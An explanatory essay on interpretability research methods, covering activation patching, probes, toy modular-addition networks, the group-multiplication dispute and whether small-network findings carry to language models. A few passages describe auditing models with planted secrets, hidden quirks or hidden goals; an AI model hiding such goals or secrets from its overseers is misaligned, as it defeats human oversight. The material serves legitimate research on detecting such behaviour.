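# Clean small experiments and noisy large ones in interpretability research, and how to update on inconclusive results

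## What interpretability experiments measure and what their results are meant to show

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network passes numbers representing the input through a series of layers. Each layer combines them arithmetically using stored values called weights, and the last layer yields the output. In a language model, that output is a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers design the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the weights, and nobody labels what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a resulting gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

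In an interpretability experiment, a researcher records the intermediate numbers, called activations, that a network computes while processing an input, or changes a few of them and observes what happens to the output. Both methods are used to support claims about computation, for example that a network adds numbers by rotating points around a circle, or that a model's activations contain a secret word the model never states. Recording activations can show only that some information is present, while changing them can show that the output depends on it. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that studies a network's internals and backs causal claims with interventions.

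### The recurring tools

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property of the input, such as its sentiment, from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, though later layers may not use it.

The logit lens needs no training. A language model's last step multiplies the final activations by a matrix that turns them into token scores, and the logit lens applies that matrix to an earlier layer's activations, as if the computation had stopped there. Suppose a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B. The logit lens may show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer six and reaching first place by the end. Earlier layers can store information in a format the matrix does not fit, so the logit lens can miss information that is present.

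Activation patching is an intervention. The researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", copies one activation from the Italy run into the France run, and checks how far the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. A common score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (score after patching − score on the France prompt) / (score on the Italy prompt − score on the France prompt)

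where "score" might be how strongly the model prefers Rome to Paris. A value near 1 means that the copied activation carries most of what separates the two prompts. When the two prompts differ little to begin with, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take absurd values.

Patching is also one way to find a circuit, the part of a network's computational graph said to carry out a particular behaviour. A standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. In a small two-layer model given the sequence "B C ... B", a first-layer attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies each token's identity into the next position, so the position holding C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses that information to locate C and raises C's score as the next token.

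Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for a circuit diagram. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature has one meaning.

The newest tool on the list is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained one on about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and tasks in predicting the tokens just before or after a stretch of text whose activations were recorded. They tested it on "Taboo" models, which hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. These scores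 need careful interpretation because an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains.

Interventions can also mislead. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind causal claims, lists three for activation patching: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the score captures the causal property the researcher cares about. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the second assumption failed. The patched direction combined a part that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output with a normally inactive part that did affect the output. The patch passed a signal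 from the first part to the second, which changed the answer through a pathway the network had not been using. An intervention can also make a feature the network uses look unused, because backup pathways can preserve the network's behavior when the feature is removed.

### Seeds and runs

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. A seed is the number that fixes those choices. Changing only the seed produces a sibling network, trained in the same way but not identical. A run is one complete execution of a training or analysis procedure under one seed.

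Published seed counts can mislead because they may refer to repeated training runs or to repeated analyses of one trained network. Rerunning an analysis usually takes little compute and shows how much the measurement varies. Only retraining shows whether the finding depended on an accident of that one network's training. Depending on the network, retraining may take about a minute on an ordinary processor or require a budget that only a large company can afford.

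### Four settings, in order of realism

A toy network is a small network trained from scratch on one simple task so that researchers can study it completely. The standard example comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Its one-layer network receives two numbers between 0 and 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest, so they could check its answer for every possible input. They learned the network's method only by reading its weights. It turns each number into a set of rotations, combines the rotations with the trigonometric identities for cos(a + b) and sin(a + b), and gives the highest score to the answer at which the resulting waves line up.

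Runs at this scale take very little compute. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a network of 11,856 parameters (adjustable weights) on similar arithmetic, starting from a checkpoint with a little training on text. A representative run took 67 seconds on a CPU, so Ootani could use ten or more seeds for most conditions and thirty for the closest comparisons.

A more realistic test uses a model organism, a language model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can check whether a method finds it. (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term differently, for a network that many groups study, as geneticists study the fruit fly.) In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained three harmless quirks into models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes,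 a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers know what each behaviour is, what triggers it and how often it appears, but not how the network stores it. They can therefore check whether a tool identifies the quirk, but not whether it describes the mechanism correctly.

Each organism needed between 80 and roughly 385,000 training examples, depending on the recipe. The team built 61 organisms and trained another 96 models to imitate either those organisms or models prompted to show the same quirks. The suite is large, but most of the effort went into different recipes rather than repeats of one. The team retrained with new data orderings only for the cake quirk, using three orderings in all, because they lacked the computing resources to do so for the others. Repeating the analysis was far easier. They ran sixteen replications on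 every organism for one of their tools, which adds a vector to the activations and examines the resulting text.

Researchers can also study an ordinary pretrained language model on a narrow task. In a much-cited example, GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the word "Mary". Nobody deliberately trained the model to do this, so the setting is more natural than a model organism. The researchers write the prompts and so know the correct word for each, but they don't know the circuit in advance or whether there is only one. *Position* notes that the original study patched ten attention heads without stating whether the circuit it found covered all the causal pathways.

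Analysing a model that a developer has already trained takes far less computing than training it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, analysed the Pythia models, a family built for research, on a 2022 Mac laptop, although training each one had taken about 300 billion tokens. A researcher using such models can run many analyses, but only on the networks the developer released. Trott had nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which is unusually many because most language models are trained from only one seed.

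The last case is the target model in the wild, usually a large deployed language model doing whatever its users ask. Researchers know very little about it beforehand. They have no planted behaviour to look for and no known answer to check their findings against, and the deception or hidden goal they are looking for may not exist. Outsiders often cannot read the model's activations. Szablewski and colleagues add that their strongest results generally came from comparing a model organism with the model it was made from, and many frontier models have no natural counterpart for such a comparison.

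Even for large models, the analysis need not take a prohibitive amount of compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in 10 hours on one data-centre chip, and for a 70-billion-parameter model in 90 hours on a newer one. They also trained one for Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. But those figures cover only training the oracle. Nobody retrains a deployed model nine times to see whether a circuit reappears, so there is only one independent network to study. To show that their oracle could expose hidden information, Karvonen and colleagues used models with secrets and bad habits trained into them. Without a planted secret, they would have had a hard time knowing when the oracle was right.

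### Three questions about one result

A single result from any of these settings bears on three questions, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Nanda and colleagues had a good test of whether their account was true of the network they studied. They claimed that the network relied on five particular frequencies of rotation. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. Barez and colleagues call the properties being tested necessity (the behaviour fails without the component) and sufficiency (the component preserves the behaviour when the rest is replaced), and they recommend comparing both against random components of the same size.

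A single run cannot show how much results vary from seed to seed. Ootani's early single runs suggested that training on a graphics processor instead of a CPU suppressed learning, but the effect disappeared with more seeds. The original observation described those runs accurately but did not predict later ones. Researchers can use standard errors to judge how many runs they need.

It is harder to state what it means for a finding to hold in other networks. Trott defines a "model instance" by its architecture, starting weights and training data, and asks which of these can change while a finding still holds. The answer can differ for different parts of the same finding. Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, and in all four sizes of Pythia they emerged after roughly a thousand training steps, or about two billion tokens. Their position in the network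 was much less consistent. The claim that the same head appears in other models therefore holds for timing but is weaker for position, and claims of generality should say which properties generalize.

Many researchers have hoped that the universality hypothesis is broadly true. It holds that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits, and it has been tested mainly on modular addition. Earlier work reported that networks trained on the same sums learned entirely different circuits, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) presents evidence that those circuits share an underlying geometry. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a group of just 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that handles ordinary sums as well as questions like which month falls six months after August. This does not establish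 that the circuit works exactly as the toy one does, but it makes the toy result seem less likely to be peculiar to small networks.

The settings that best answer the first two questions are often the worst for answering the third. With a toy network, researchers can test a claim on every possible input and quickly repeat the training, but the well-supported result is about a network that nobody uses. Studying a target model leaves less need to extrapolate, because it is the network that matters, but researchers have no known correct answer to check the claim against and no separately trained copy on which to repeat the experiment. Model organisms are somewhat less natural, but researchers know in advance what a tool should find in them. Narrow tasks in pretrained models preserve natural behaviour, but without that advance knowledge.

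*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes an ideal network for the whole field to study, and its requirements conflict in the same way. The network should be easy and cheap to use, have a training process that others can replicate, come in several copies trained from different seeds, and be representative of a broad range of systems. Small networks meet the first few requirements more easily, but large ones are better suited to the last. The Pythia models are a partial compromise. They were trained on ordinary text and come in nine seeds per size, but the largest that Trott examined has 410 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of the Llama model with the addition circuit.

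## Why toy networks give clean answers, and why a clean answer can still be wrong

A toy network is easier to understand than a language model partly because it is small and partly because researchers choose what it learns. If a network only adds pairs of numbers, an analyst doesn't have to separate its mechanism for addition from those for grammar or geography. There are also few possible inputs. Even the larger of the two main tasks below has only 14,400, and a computer can run a trained network on all of them in seconds.

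Training also clears much of the mess from these networks. They usually memorise their training examples early and only much later, often abruptly, begin to answer new ones correctly, which is called grokking. Training includes weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, and Nanda and colleagues found evidence that it removes the memorised answers once a general method has formed. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analysed only networks that had finished this process, because these often contain cleaner circuits, so some of the clarity comes from the choice of when to examine a network.

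The tasks come from well-understood parts of mathematics, and without that knowledge a researcher could mistake a tidy mechanism for noise. Networks that multiply remainders, rather than add them, once appeared to use every available frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the wrong choice of analysis. When the divisor is prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents. With divisor 7, for instance, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, and their product is 3⁵ = 5. When the network's weights are sorted by exponent, they show a few clear frequencies, much as they do for addition.

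Finally, retraining a toy network takes little compute. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained the same small network from 50 seeds, and Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on two closely related tasks. Despite these advantages, the two teams disagreed about what their networks were doing. Stander and colleagues concluded that even in this setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

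### Adding numbers on a circle

The addition network of Nanda and colleagues, which uses the divisor 113, has an embedding that gives each number a list of 128 learned values. The researchers found that these values place the numbers around several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/113. The network relies on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

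Take 100 + 20, which leaves a remainder of 7. On the circle with frequency 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of a turn. Ignoring complete turns, 100 sits 44/113 of the way round and 20 sits 54/113 of the way round. Adding the two angles gives 98/113, which is exactly where 7 sits. The network never handles the angles directly. It works with their sines and cosines, using the identities mentioned earlier, such as

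cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then gives each candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

On one circle, the nearest wrong answer is only 1/113 of a turn from the correct one and scores about 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network adds the scores from five circles, which gives the correct answer a much larger lead because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually further away on the others.

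Nanda and colleagues had other evidence for this account besides the removal of frequencies described earlier. The matrix that turns the network's neurons into scores is a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, plus a remainder below 0.55% of the matrix's size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's variation. When the researchers replaced those neurons' activity with the formula's values, the loss (a measure of error) rose by 3% and accuracy did not change.

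They also replaced the network's own scores with a weighted sum of the five cosine waves, and the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. This is strong evidence, because it suggests that what the formula leaves out is mostly noise and not another part of the method. Few results in interpretability are this complete, and the team reported broadly consistent findings for networks with other depths, divisors and amounts of training data.

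### A second algorithm for the same sum

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found networks that use the same circles in a different way. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared two designs, one with ordinary attention heads and one with attention fixed so that every position counted equally.

The difference matters because the method Nanda and colleagues found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, multiplies values from one number by values from the other. Attention can do this, but a network without attention has to rely on ReLU neurons, which add up their inputs and output zero if the total is negative. Multiplying with these neurons is awkward.

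The network with fixed attention uses a method that the researchers named the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite "slices" contains it. The trouble comes when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines cross. In symbols, with *w* = 2π*k*/59, the two methods give a candidate *c* these scores:

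Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Because of the extra factor, a Pizza network's score for the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two inputs are, unlike a Clock network's. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a scale where 0 means the distance accounts for all the variation in that score and 1 means it accounts for none. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

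"The Clock and the Pizza" also isolated individual circles in the fixed-attention network and compared the network's scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula could easily have read the 75% as imperfect confirmation of it.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention gradually and saw a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched only at stronger attention. Many runs fitted neither description. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, as did about 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The researchers deliberately tested a wide range of designs and set a strict threshold for what counted as a circle, so these percentages are not the odds for a typical network. They are still low enough to rule out the idea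 that small networks always add by the Clock. The original account remained correct for the network it described, but that network had learned one of several possible solutions.

How different the solutions are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents evidence that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, if a neuron with frequency 15 responds strongly to a number, it also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it, because 59/15 is close to 4. Each such neuron narrows the answer to a scattered set of candidates, and neurons with different frequencies together single one out. A researcher who asks which neurons multiply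 what will find two algorithms, but may find only one by asking how the network narrows down the answer.

### The group-multiplication dispute

Addition with remainders is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every element can be undone. Chughtai and colleagues asked in 2023 whether the circle method was a special case of a method that works for all finite groups. Their main example was S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other.

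Their explanation relies on matrix representations. A representation assigns a square grid of numbers to each rearrangement so that multiplying two grids matches performing one rearrangement after the other. The simplest useful one for S5, the sign representation, uses 1 × 1 grids, with +1 for rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 grids. For addition with remainders, the grids are rotations, which give the same circles as before.

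According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies the result by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. That total is largest when the product is the identity matrix. If the representation gives every rearrangement a different matrix, this happens only for the correct candidate.

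They had good evidence for much of this. In the network they studied most closely, the embeddings used only 17 of 120 available dimensions, exactly the number needed for the sign and standard representations. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard representation's product raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. The evidence for the middle step, multiplication, was weaker. They could show in detail how neurons multiplied only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. For the 4 × 4 matrices, they inferred multiplication because the product was present in the neurons' activity, where it made up about 11% of the relevant neurons' variation.

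They also retrained on seven groups with four seeds each. Three of the S5 rows show how much the details changed. "Standard-sign" is the standard representation multiplied by the sign, and 5d-a and 5d-b are two representations with 5 × 5 matrices.

| Seed | Representations learned, in order | Test loss | Variation in output scores explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | 3.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 39.05% |
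| 2 | sign, standard | 2.94 × 10⁻⁶ | 84.81% |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | 4.32 × 10⁻⁶ | 59.89% |

All three networks solve the task with very little error, but they use different sets of representations. In 50 further runs on S5, the sign and standard representations appeared most often, and the one representation with 6 × 6 matrices never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues called this evidence for "weak" universality, in which networks share a family of solutions, and against "strong" universality, in which they all learn the same one.

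The closely studied network had 84.8% of its output variation explained (last column, second row), while the other three S5 seeds had between 39% and 60%. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the shortfall to ReLU neurons, which can only approximate matrix multiplication. That explanation was reasonable, but it placed the unexplained part in the step whose workings they had not shown.

Stander and colleagues rebuilt the same set-up, trained 128 networks on S5 and another 100 on the rearrangements of six objects, and found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond the single-number case. Instead, almost every neuron responded identically to all the rearrangements within a block, called a coset. One coset, for example, contains every rearrangement that sends object 5 to place 1.

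A neuron of this kind can detect whether the combined rearrangement belongs to that block. The first rearrangement moves object 5 to an intermediate place, and the second moves the contents of an intermediate place to place 1. Object 5 ends up in place 1 only if those two places are the same. The neuron's weights give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one rearrangement and the same values with opposite signs for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the places match. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, the network can identify any rearrangement.

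ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs mirrored neurons to distinguish zero from everything else. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would work better with the absolute value in place of ReLU, and its average loss did fall, from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted their account equally well. A network that counts how many cosets two rearrangements share will produce scores that correlate with the diagonal totals, even if it never multiplies a matrix.

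In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues argued that both teams had found real properties of individual neurons but neither had explained how the neurons worked together. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box. The coset account was consistent with many different weights, including some that would make the network perform badly, and it left out the bias terms (constants added to the scores).

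Wu and colleagues' own account is geometric. The standard representation acts on five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and every rearrangement of the five objects permutes these points. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points. Wu and colleagues proved that if a neuron's weights for one input have both the representation property and the coset property, they must come from a set of points like this. The account also explains why, across seeds, networks learn standard more often than standard-sign, even though both use 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest suitable set has 5 points for standard and 10 for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign.

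To compare explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about accuracy. Their program takes a trained network and builds an idealised version that follows the proposed explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the correct answer's score exceeds every other score in the idealised version, and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must be right. The proportion of inputs that pass this test is a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the real network. This guarantee holds even when the explanation is bad, though it may be too low to be useful.

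Checking every input directly showed that 100 networks trained on S5 had an average accuracy of 100%. The coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The geometric explanation gave a guaranteed minimum of 50.4% on average, with most networks close to either 100% or 0%, and 45 of them at 95% or above. Its proof was also about three times as fast as checking every input, which matters because a proof as slow as brute force would not need an explanation. Many of the failures had a visible cause, such as missing pairs of points. Among the 55% of networks without these defects, the guaranteed minimum averaged 91.7%.

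The guarantee of zero for the coset explanation is only weak evidence against it. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for this rival explanation as well as for their own, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one may only mean that nobody has found a good way to write the proof. Their criticism of the earlier interventions is stronger. They repeated the interventions on a network in which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results pointed in the same direction. At least some of the successful predictions made by Stander and colleagues would therefore have come true even if their explanation had been wrong.

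As of 2026, researchers generally consider the original disagreement resolved, though some networks are still not understood. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) describe the first two papers as partly correct but incomparable because of their methods. They use the case to call for continuous public review of interpretability results. "Incomparable" seems too strong, since both teams trained the same architecture on the same task. The teams looked for different patterns in the weights, and both patterns were present.

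Other recent work predicts what a network will learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks mathematically, but trains them on the complete table of answers, in two separate stages, to simplify the analysis. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, a preprint dated 3 December, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) credit Wu and colleagues with reconciling the earlier accounts. They calculate from the task alone where a network's embeddings should end up. For S5, they predict a particular set of 16 out of 120 dimensions. In 20 ordinary runs, the median network took 64,050 training steps to generalise. When they confined the network to those dimensions from the start, it took 150 steps. When they left it only the sign representation, its accuracy could not exceed 1 in 60, as they had calculated in advance.

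This is a harder test than earlier explanations faced, because the researchers committed to a prediction before training. It still leaves open a choice between two equally small sets of dimensions, and it concerns the embeddings more than how neurons combine them. The explanation also gives no useful guarantee for about half of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained.

### When several explanations fit the same network

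In the group-multiplication dispute, more careful work eventually reconciled the competing accounts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers can always expect this. They borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate can pass the chosen tests. They used networks small enough that they could list the candidates and count how many passed.

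Their first example computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. They found 45,543 interpretations in all, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

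They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. For each of two candidate algorithms, they searched for neurons that could represent its intermediate steps, swapped those neurons' values between inputs, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from the two searches contradict each other, because they describe different steps or put the same steps in different places.

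As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are underestimates, since the team skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the improvement levelled off after four gates.

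XOR is an extreme case. It has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so very different explanations can easily agree on all of them. A network that must get thousands of sums right probably allows fewer competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

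Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control a network's output may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so reliably, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers state such goals openly. Finding out which algorithm the network runs takes stricter tests. One option is to require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving out any component, which current tests usually don't require. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may not have the problem, but argue that anyone who thinks it disappears with scale should show why.

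## Whether findings in small networks hold in larger ones

Researchers first described the induction circuit in two-layer attention-only networks. Its copying heads, called induction heads, have since turned up in language models of many sizes, probably in part because copying is so useful. In the training text used in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), a model could have predicted 31.7% of the tokens by copying.

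Induction heads therefore exist in large networks as well as tiny ones, but the claim that they are important has held up less well. Early work proposed them as the main mechanism behind in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to its weights.

### Induction heads and learning from examples

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested that claim in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with a rival candidate, function-vector heads. If a prompt lists words with their opposites, for example, a function-vector head produces a vector that represents the task of giving opposites. Adding such vectors to a model's activations can make the model give opposites even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

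To score heads for induction, they gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how much attention each head paid to the token it should copy. To score heads for function vectors, they averaged each head's output over ordinary prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer taught the task, inserted the averaged output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

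Disabling the top induction heads reduced the models' accuracy on 19 tasks. This seems to support the original claim, but some of the loss may be due to overlap with function-vector heads. Induction and function-vector scores are correlated, and a typical top induction head had a higher function-vector score than about 90% of heads. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when the same number of random heads were disabled. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

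Model size is only part of the explanation. The early work measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains most of the conflict with earlier results. Some of the apparent failure to carry over to larger models therefore comes from a change in what researchers meant by in-context learning.

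Induction heads still play a large role in other experiments. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers removed all the induction heads from three Qwen2.5 models and tested them on predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse than before. Removing the same number of random other heads had little effect. This is good evidence that the models needed their induction heads, but predicting these sequences is closer to copying than most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks are. The comparison with random heads also doesn't show whether some of the induction heads were function-vector heads too.

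A model's size alone doesn't determine how much it relies on induction, because the way it gets its depth also matters. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with models that gain layers during training or pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Removing many induction heads, but not the top function-vector heads, hurt learning from examples more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one.

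Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, but the reverse never happened. They speculate that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex mechanism. If so, a very small or briefly trained network may show only the first stage of what a large model learns.

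### What changes with size

A toy network has few features to represent and can often give each one its own dimension. A language model has many more features than dimensions, so features have to share dimensions, which is called superposition. Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If only the first feature is active, the network reads back 1 for it and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero. If the first two are active together, each reads back as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true value. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rarely active at the same time.

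Superposition also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and expand them again. Each feature should connect only to itself, so the other 9,900 connections should be zero. Many are not, because the features overlap. Olah and colleagues call these nonzero connections interference weights. They are real, but they don't help the network do its task.

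Nanda and colleagues could read their network's method for addition from its weights. In a language model, the same approach would pick up interference along with the useful connections. Ignoring small weights doesn't solve this, because useful weights and interference can overlap in size. They do for one feature in a small language model, which responds to base64-encoded text.

Experiments that remove a component can understate its effect when the network has backup pathways that compensate for the loss. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing sentences with "Mary", name-mover heads copy the right name into the output. Other heads, called copy-suppression heads, lower the score of repeated names that the model already strongly predicts. If a name-mover head adds 3 to Mary's score and copy suppression responds by subtracting 1, removing the name-mover also removes the reason for the suppression,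 so the score falls by only 2 rather than 3. A toy network with one or two heads has fewer ways to compensate.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, saw attention heads replace one another during training. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" faded late in training, just as a head in a later layer began to do the same thing. The model's performance on the tasks stayed fairly steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which some components make up for the loss of others, may have contributed, but they did not test this.

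Language models also receive a much wider range of inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) examines why this matters, using two-layer networks trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The trained networks did this perfectly on familiar bracket patterns and almost perfectly on new ones. On nesting deeper than any in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

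Friedman and colleagues then made simplified copies of the networks, much as an analyst simplifies activations to plot them. In one copy, they kept only four dimensions of the vectors that control attention in the second layer. On familiar patterns, the copy made the same prediction as the original almost every time. On new patterns, their predictions diverged considerably because the copy failed where the original still worked. An analyst who understood the copy perfectly would have predicted mistakes that the original doesn't make.

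Another simplification forced the second layer to attend only to the highest-scoring bracket. The simplified copy matched the original network on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so an analyst relying on the copy would have overestimated how well the network handles deeper nesting. A simplified copy can therefore match the original on one kind of unfamiliar input but not on another.

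The four-dimensional copy probably failed because its dimensions came from a sample of 1,000 training strings. These dimensions captured coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the network needed for harder cases. Choosing the dimensions from more varied data might help, but the method would still discard a feature that accounts for little of the variation in the activations, even if that feature matters a great deal for unfamiliar inputs.

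The same gap appeared in four-layer networks that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was widest for tasks that need precise copying. Simplifying one head, which behaves like an induction head, reduced agreement with the original network to 75% on repeated words in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because ordinary code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

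These networks are small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. Still, researchers used similar simplifications on the arithmetic networks in the previous section, and nobody can check a language model on every possible input as they did there. An early attempt to explain arithmetic in Anthropic's language models went wrong because the researcher looked only at arithmetic expressions. Interesting patterns soon appeared, but on the full range of training text the components also did other things, which were often their main function.

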